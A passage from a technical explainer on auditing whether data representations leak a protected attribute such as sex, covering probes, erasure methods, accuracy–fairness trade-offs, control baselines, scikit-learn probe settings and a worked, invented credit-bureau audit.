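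An auditor who used only an overall probe would rank the two erasers wrongly for this purpose, because the attacker without the diagnosis scored 0.857 after TC-LEACE and 0.804 after LEACE. A third method, which regresses the vectors on S and subtracts the fitted part, made the leak worse, raising a neural network's within-label AUROC from 0.877 on the original vectors to 0.944.

The right test depends on what the owner promised. A hospital that shares vectors for diagnosis has accepted whatever the diagnosis reveals about S, so the within-label test fits its promise. If a credit bureau promised equal approval rates, information about S that comes through repayment is still leakage, so the overall probe is appropriate.

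### How much accuracy invariance costs

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, quantified what a bank gives up if it approves both groups at the same rate. Suppose a classifier approves a share q of each group. If a share r of a group would repay, the classifier must be wrong about at least |r − q| of that group, because the number it approves doesn't match the number who repay. The two groups' error rates, e₁ and e₀, therefore satisfy

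e₁ + e₀ ≥ |r₁ − q| + |q − r₀| ≥ |b|.

In the loan example, the error rates add up to at least 60 percentage points, so the classifier is wrong about at least 30% of one group. If the approval rates differ by Δ, the error rates add up to at least |b| − Δ.

The result also sets a minimum for the best attacker's balanced accuracy. The gap Δ can't exceed D, the total variation distance between the groups' representations, so D is at least |b| − (e₁ + e₀). If a classifier in the loan example is wrong about 10% of each group, D is at least 0.40 and the best attacker has a balanced accuracy of at least 0.70, whatever encoder is used.

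Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on Adult by training networks against an adversary with different strengths:

| Strength of the adversarial term | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0.275 | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 2.8 points |

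The errors rise as the gap shrinks, which they take as confirmation of their theory. But b is only 0.197 on Adult, and the ordinary network's error rates already add up to more than that. The theorem therefore didn't require any loss of accuracy here, and it gives no minimum for leakage at this level of accuracy. At a strength of 5, most of the gap had disappeared, while overall error had risen by less than one point.

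In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) prove that a fair encoder can't be both effective and harmless when the training and test data have the same distribution. Effective means that it removes information about S that an ordinary encoder would have kept, and harmless means that it loses nothing useful for predicting Y. The proof assumes that an ordinary encoder keeps only what helps to predict Y. Any information about S that it keeps must then help to predict Y in training, so removing that information must hurt performance on test data from the same distribution.

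That assumption describes an ideal encoder with unlimited data. Real encoders often keep information that their task doesn't need, and removing that information could be both effective and harmless. Still, the paper's experiments support its practical conclusion. Across 11 combinations of dataset and attribute from five collections of medical images, adversarial training either left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both groups.

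Adversarial training sometimes helped when the training data had a bias that the test data lacked. It helped mainly when the bias changed how the disease appeared in one group's images and S was easy to predict from the images. When S was hard to predict, trying to remove it often reduced accuracy substantially, perhaps because the same features carried information about the disease. These results from Jones and colleagues suggest that a modest probe score is a poor reason to retrain a diagnostic model. They concern diagnostic accuracy, so they aren't evidence against removing S for privacy or to equalise approval rates.

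### Features that any encoder would pass on

A high score may also reflect what the probe learned more than what the encoder learned. For example, if Z preserves people's postcodes, a flexible probe can learn which group is more common in each postcode, even if the encoder learned nothing about groups.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem in language models. Their probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the word vectors of the language model ELMo. A probe could do this by recognising each word and memorising its usual tag. To measure how well a probe memorises, they built a control task:

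1. Assign each distinct word a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
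| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural network was barely more accurate than the linear probe on real tags but much better at memorising random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weaker evidence than the linear probe's accuracy that ELMo had learned about grammar.

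*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks don't resemble real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it one tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. The paper instead proposes comparing the representation with a simple function of the input. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that the two approaches largely selected the same probes in tests on English, French and Spanish. Researchers still use the original control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

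An auditor could adapt the idea by giving each postcode a random label. If a probe can predict these labels for new people from the same postcodes, it can use Z to tell postcodes apart and could learn any attribute that differs between them. If the data has no unit like postcode that several people share, a probe can't predict random labels for new people, and the control amounts to the permutation test described earlier.

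Another baseline, a probe on the raw records, is easier to interpret. Unless the encoder takes S as an input, it can't add information about S, so the difference between the raw-record score and the representation's score is a rough guide to how much information the encoder removed or made harder to use. In *LATTE*, simple summaries of the bank transactions predicted gender almost as well as the trained vectors did.

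The other baseline is an encoder with random weights. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's basic word vectors through an untrained network, and a linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy. This was close to the 96.6% on ELMo's second trained layer, although selectivity was lower (20.6 versus 31.4).

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) used the same kind of baseline for gender in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. Their measure of how easily a probe can extract gender is compression, which comes from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). The probe trains on growing portions of the data and predicts the labels it hasn't yet seen. Compression is high if the probe predicts those labels well after only a few examples, and about 1 if the vectors don't help.

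| Version of the language model RoBERTa | Gender of a biography's subject | Stereotypical gender of a profession |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 5.61 | 0.83 |
| Pre-trained on general text | 10.12 | 0.96 |
| Further trained on the task | 4.12 | 1.98 |

The model for the biographies was trained to predict the subject's profession. A probe could extract gender from it, but less easily than from a model with random weights, probably because the biographies contain words such as "she" and "husband" that even a random network passes on. The probe's result therefore doesn't show that training taught the model about gender. For the second column, the task was to work out which words refer to the same person, and the researchers masked the pronouns before probing. Only the model trained on this task had a compression well above 1, so training probably added the stereotype in this case.

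These baselines help to explain where a leak came from, but someone who buys the biography vectors can recover gender from them whether the leak came from training or from the word "she" in the text. If an untrained encoder leaks just as much, an owner who promised to hide gender has still failed to remove it.

### Encoded but not used

A classifier can ignore part of a representation. If one coordinate of Z is a copy of S and the classifier gives it no weight, a probe can identify everyone's group even if the classifier treats the groups alike. The bound on the demographic parity gap allows this, because D only limits how large the gap can be.

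Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, tested whether probe scores were related to unfair decisions. They trained classifiers to predict the sentiment of tweets and the professions of people in biographies, with several bias-reduction methods. For each classifier, they measured how well a probe recovered the protected attribute and how much the rate of correct classification for each label differed between groups. They found no correlation between the two measures.

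The choice of methods probably contributed to this result. One method, for example, deliberately gives the model demographic information to make its predictions fairer, so its representations should leak a lot of that information. Invariance also doesn't guarantee fairness by the measure used, as the earlier example with opposite errors in the two groups showed. The result is good evidence against using a probe score as a substitute for checking error rates, but it doesn't show that leakage is harmless.

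Orgad and colleagues found that the relation between compression and bias depended on the task. When the task was working out which words refer to the same person, compression explained about 80% of the variation in most measures of bias. For professions, it explained at most 35%, and often less than 10%. They then froze each model's encoder and retrained only its final layer on the original, unbalanced biographies. The last two columns below give the correlation, across professions, between the share of women in a profession and the gap in how often the model recognises that profession for women and men. A value of 0 would mean no such pattern.

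| Training data | Compression | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Extra copies added to balance gender | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Examples dropped to balance gender | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping examples seemed to work best until the researchers replaced the final layer and most of the bias came back. The probe had already found nearly as much gender information in this model as in the ordinary one. In another experiment, the researchers left the pre-trained encoder unchanged and trained only a final layer on the balanced data. The correlation was just 0.15, so the final layer alone can make decisions fairer without removing anything from Z.

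A company that uses one fixed classifier can therefore learn more by testing the classifier's decisions than by probing its encoder. A bureau that releases vectors can't rely on such a test, because every buyer trains a new final layer. The bureau can use the probe as a warning about future classifiers, which no test of the current one could provide.

A probe also does not reliably show which features of Z a classifier uses. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) considers a representation with one set of coordinates for gender and another for profession. Even if the gender coordinates separate men and women perfectly, a linear probe may also put weight on the profession coordinates. This is because training favours a wide margin between the groups, and using profession widens the margin if it also predicts gender for the people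 closest to the boundary. An eraser that deletes the probe's direction then removes some information about profession and may leave some about gender.

They tested this with classifiers trained on data with only one value of the attribute, so using it could not have helped them in training. Iterative nullspace projection, an eraser of this kind, should not have affected their accuracy. But when the task label and the attribute were associated, accuracy eventually fell below 60% on two collections of tweets and to chance on a collection of sentence pairs. Some researchers treat such a fall as evidence that a model was using the attribute, but these results show that the inference is unreliable.

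In adversarial training on the sentence pairs, the probe's accuracy stopped falling at a level set by the association between the task label and the attribute. This level is the label-only ceiling, expressed as accuracy. Kumar and colleagues point out that an encoder with no features specific to the attribute would produce such a score, but so could one that still had them.

To find out whether a classifier uses S, they suggest looking at people for whom the usual association between Y and S fails, such as members of group 1 who don't repay and members of group 0 who do. A classifier that relies on S will do badly on them. Their spuriousness score compares its accuracy on these people with that of a reference classifier trained on people from only one group:

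spuriousness = |1 − accuracy / reference accuracy|.

If the classifier's accuracy is 60% and the reference's is 80%, the score is 0.25. An artificial text dataset also made it possible to change the attribute directly in the input and measure how much the predictions changed. The two measures had a correlation of 0.83.

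## How should the test be run and reported?

An auditor who picks the metric or the probe after seeing the test scores can easily make a leaky representation look clean, so most decisions have to come first. A sensible order is:

1. State the claim, the likely attacker and what the attacker would have besides Z.
2. Split people, not records, into training, validation and test sets.
3. Encode everyone exactly as for the release.
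4. Fix the probes, metrics and margins in a dated plan.
5. Plant a known signal in Z and check that the probes find it.
6. Tune each probe on the validation set.
7. Score each probe once on the test set.
8. Report every probe, with its accuracy on each group.

In an invented example, a credit bureau wants to give banks a vector of 50 numbers for each loan applicant and claims that the vectors don't reveal sex. The auditor has records of 30,000 applicants that were not used to develop the encoder, and 67% of these applicants are men (S = 1). The auditor splits the records into 18,000 for training, 6,000 for validation and 6,000 for testing.

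### The claim and the attacker

The bureau claims that no bank can use a vector to predict an applicant's sex with a balanced accuracy above 0.52, because "the vectors hide sex" is too vague to test. If the claim is true, approval rates for men and women could differ by at most 4 percentage points. Probes can refute the claim, but proving it would require a certificate.

The likely attacker is a bank that knows the sex of its own customers and trains a model on their vectors. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* assumes a similar attacker for the chest X-rays, such as a hospital that uses its own patients' records to infer the treatment history of other patients in the release. That attacker can train any kind of model and use the diagnosis if the release includes it. If the bureau sends repayment records along with the vectors, the auditor should include them in the probe's inputs.

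### Splitting by person

Suppose each applicant has three records, and 80% of all records go into the training set at random. About 96% of the test records then belong to someone who is also in the training set, and a flexible probe may recognise that person. The auditor should instead put all of a person's records in the same set. For an attribute that relatives usually share, such as ethnicity, keeping whole households together is safer.

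The margin of error also depends on how many people the records come from. If 6,000 test records come from 2,000 people, the true margin can be 1.7 times as wide as the usual formula gives for 6,000 records. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* accounts for this by resampling patients rather than individual records when it computes intervals.

The same paper fits the eraser and trains the attackers on different people. This is right if the owner will apply an already fitted eraser to new people. If the owner will instead fit the eraser on the vectors it releases, the audit should do the same. On the main X-ray encoder, a neural network's within-label AUROC after LEACE was 0.771 for new patients but 0.740 when the researchers fitted LEACE on the released vectors.

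### Encoding what the bank will receive

Some encoders output a distribution for each person, and the owner can release either its mean or a random draw from it. Louizos and colleagues tested random draws. Suppose an encoder gives all men one mean and all women another, 0.2 apart, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. Releasing the mean would reveal each person's sex. A classifier given one draw could reach a balanced accuracy of at most Φ(0.1) = 0.54, but the average of 25 draws would raise that limit to Φ(0.5) = 0.69. If a bank can request the same applicant's vector repeatedly, the auditor should average as many draws as the bank could collect. The auditor should also round the numbers exactly as the bureau will.

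### Metrics and margins

The plan should name balanced accuracy and AUROC as the main metrics, and it needs two margins. One is the smallest leak that would do harm, which the bureau's claim puts at 0.52. The other is the smallest leak that the test can distinguish from noise. With 4,020 men and 1,980 women in the test set, the standard error of balanced accuracy near chance is at most

½ √(0.25/4,020 + 0.25/1,980) = 0.0069,

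so a test at the 5% level would detect a probe with a true balanced accuracy of 0.52 about 90% of the time.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* estimated its noise margin by shuffling S in the attackers' training data and recording how far above 0.5 the within-label AUROC still rose. The margin was 0.023 for the celebrity photographs but 0.079 for the X-rays, where few patients had a tube without a collapsed lung. An X-ray score below 0.579 would therefore have been inconclusive. The researchers treat this margin as a limit of detection, not an acceptable amount of leakage, and other auditors should do the same.

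They also fixed their hypotheses in advance and left the photographs of 80% of the people unexamined until the main experiment. They had no held-out X-rays, and they disclose that they had explored the X-ray data before writing the plan.

### Settings for the linear probe

The auditor should first standardise each coordinate using its mean and standard deviation in the training set, because scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, a common probe, penalises large weights by default. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.001 within each group, and the group means also differ by 0.001. The best weight is 1,000, but with the invented audit's training set and the default penalty, the fitted weight would be only about 4. After standardising, the penalty would hardly affect the weight.

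C is the inverse of the penalty's strength and defaults to 1. The auditor can try values from 0.01 to 100 on the validation set. Setting C=np.inf removes the penalty. Older code often used penalty=None for this, but scikit-learn deprecated the penalty argument in version 1.8 and plans to remove it in 1.10.

Setting class_weight='balanced' weights each person by n/(2nₛ), where n is the number of people in the training set and nₛ is the number in that person's group. In the invented audit, each man has a weight of 0.75 and each woman 1.52, so the two groups have equal total weight.

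Software updates can change a probe's score, so the auditor should report the version. scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) lists two relevant changes:

- With 32-bit data, logistic regression now computes its gradients in 32-bit precision by default. An encoder can hide a leak in small decimals, so it is safer to convert the vectors to 64-bit first.
- LogisticRegressionCV, which chooses C automatically, still selects by accuracy, but will switch to log loss in version 1.11. Accuracy is a poor guide with unequal groups, so the auditor should set the scoring to AUROC explicitly.

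From version 1.10, scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* defaults to the 'auto' solver, whose choice of algorithm can change without a deprecation warning. Naming a specific solver avoids this.

### Settings for the random forest

In version 1.6, scikit-learn's *RandomForestClassifier* grows 100 trees by default, allows leaves with a single person and weights everyone equally. These defaults are not ideal for detecting a weakly encoded protected attribute.

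**Number of trees.** If a person's score would settle at 0.5 with unlimited trees, its standard error is 0.05 with 100 fully grown trees and 0.016 with 1,000. The only drawback of adding trees is longer computing time. To check whether the forest has enough trees, one can train it twice with different random seeds and see whether the validation AUROC changes.

**Leaf size.** Suppose 60% of the people in some region of Z are men. A leaf there with one training example has the right majority label 60% of the time, compared with about 93% for a leaf with 51. But larger leaves can blur a narrow pattern, so minimum sizes of 1, 10 and 50 are worth trying on the validation set.

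**Class weights.** When every leaf is pure, reweighting the people in a leaf cannot change its label, so weights affect only where the trees split. The forest may still predict the larger group for most people. Since version 1.9, forests instead use sample weights to decide how often each person enters a tree's resample, so the same weights can produce different predictions than in earlier versions. In either case, the auditor should choose the forest's threshold on the validation set.

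### Positive controls

A probe's failure is informative only if the probe would have found a leak of the size that matters. To check this, the auditor can plant one:

1. Shuffle S to create a fake attribute S′ with the same group sizes and no link to Z.
2. Change the vectors of everyone with S′ = 1 by a known amount.
3. Run the whole procedure, including tuning, to predict S′.
4. Repeat with new shuffles, and count how often the probe beats chance.

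Without the shuffle, a probe could pass the control by using a real leak. The table gives three signals of equal strength, assuming 50 independent normal coordinates. For each signal, the rule in the second column has a balanced accuracy of 0.57.

| Change for people with S′ = 1 | Rule that reaches 0.57 | Probe that should find it |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.35 standard deviations to one coordinate | One cut | Both |
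| Add 0.05 standard deviations to every coordinate | Cut on the sum | Linear |
| Stretch one coordinate by a factor of 1.35 around its mean | Two cuts | Forest |

Testing the bureau's limit of 0.52 requires a weaker signal, a shift of 0.10 standard deviations in one coordinate. A linear probe would average a balanced accuracy of only about 0.513 on this signal, because it must estimate 50 weights from 18,000 people. The chance of detection is roughly 60%, compared with the 90% calculated for a probe whose true balanced accuracy is 0.52. The control includes the error from estimating the weights, which the standard formula leaves out.

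As a related check, Cerrato and colleagues recommend testing encoders on data with known distributions. They suggest particle-physics data because physicists understand some "control" regions of it well. Their charts of a ReLU network's leakage also show the score on the original data, which can serve as another positive control. If a probe can't predict S from raw records that clearly reveal it, its failure on Z is not evidence that the encoder hid S.

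### Scores in the invented audit

Suppose the auditor skipped the positive controls and left the class weights and the threshold of 0.5 at their defaults. The linear probe has an accuracy of 0.670 and a balanced accuracy of 0.501, and the forest has 0.674 and 0.570. Let a₁ be the accuracy on men and a₀ the accuracy on women. Then

accuracy = 0.67a₁ + 0.33a₀ and balanced accuracy = (a₁ + a₀)/2,

which gives

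a₁ = (accuracy − 0.66 × balanced accuracy) / 0.34.

For the forest, a₁ is (0.674 − 0.3762)/0.34 = 0.876, and a₀ is 1.140 − 0.876 = 0.264. The table adds 95% intervals.

| | Linear probe | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Men classified correctly | 4,012 of 4,020 | 3,521 of 4,020 |
| Accuracy on men | 99.8% (99.7–99.9) | 87.6% (86.6–88.6) |
| Women classified correctly | 8 of 1,980 | 523 of 1,980 |
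| Accuracy on women | 0.4% (0.1–0.7) | 26.4% (24.5–28.4) |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.501 (0.499–0.503) | 0.570 (0.559–0.581) |
| Plain accuracy | 67.0% | 67.4% |

Plain accuracy would not have revealed the leak. Predicting "man" for everyone is right 67.0% of the time, and the forest's accuracy is only 0.4 percentage points higher. The two differ only on the 1,022 people the forest labelled as women, and it was right about 523 of them. If each of those labels had an even chance of being right, at least 523 would be right about 24% of the time.

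51% of the people the random forest labelled as women were women, compared with 33% of all applicants. The forest's balanced accuracy is more than 12 standard errors above chance. A bank that approved only the people labelled as women would approve 26.4% of women and 12.4% of men, a gap of 14 points, and would clearly fail the 80% rule.

The linear probe's result is much less informative than its narrow interval suggests. The probe labelled just 16 people as women, so its balanced accuracy had to be close to 0.5. A positive control would have revealed this problem because, with the same settings, a planted shift of 0.35 standard deviations in one coordinate would have given a balanced accuracy of about 0.51 instead of 0.57. The auditor should report the linear probe's AUROC, then repeat the test with balanced weights on new people.

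### Reporting every probe

Reporting only the probe that did best on the validation set can hide a leak. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* chose between logistic regression and a neural network this way, but its X-ray validation sets had only one to nine images with a tube but no collapsed lung, too few to select by within-label AUROC. It selected by overall AUROC instead, which sometimes favoured logistic regression. On two encoders, the selected probes had within-label AUROCs of 0.671 and 0.648, while the neural network reached 0.723 and 0.731. The paper reports both sets of scores, so readers can see the difference.

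Results from repeated splits need similar detail. Machado de Freitas and Geiger plotted the median of five splits for each probe, next to the majority-class rate and the probe's score on the original data. Those baselines are useful, but a median alone doesn't show how much the five scores varied.

The invented audit supports this statement: "A random forest predicted sex from the vectors of 6,000 applicants with a balanced accuracy of 0.570 (95% interval 0.559 to 0.581, chance 0.5). Neither the encoder nor the probe was trained on these applicants. The bureau's claimed limit of 0.52 is therefore wrong."

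A linear probe that scored at chance and a forest that was only 0.4 points more accurate than always predicting "man" do not support the conclusion that the vectors hide sex. It would also be unsafe to write that banks can reach at most 0.570, because that figure is only a lower bound on what they can reach.
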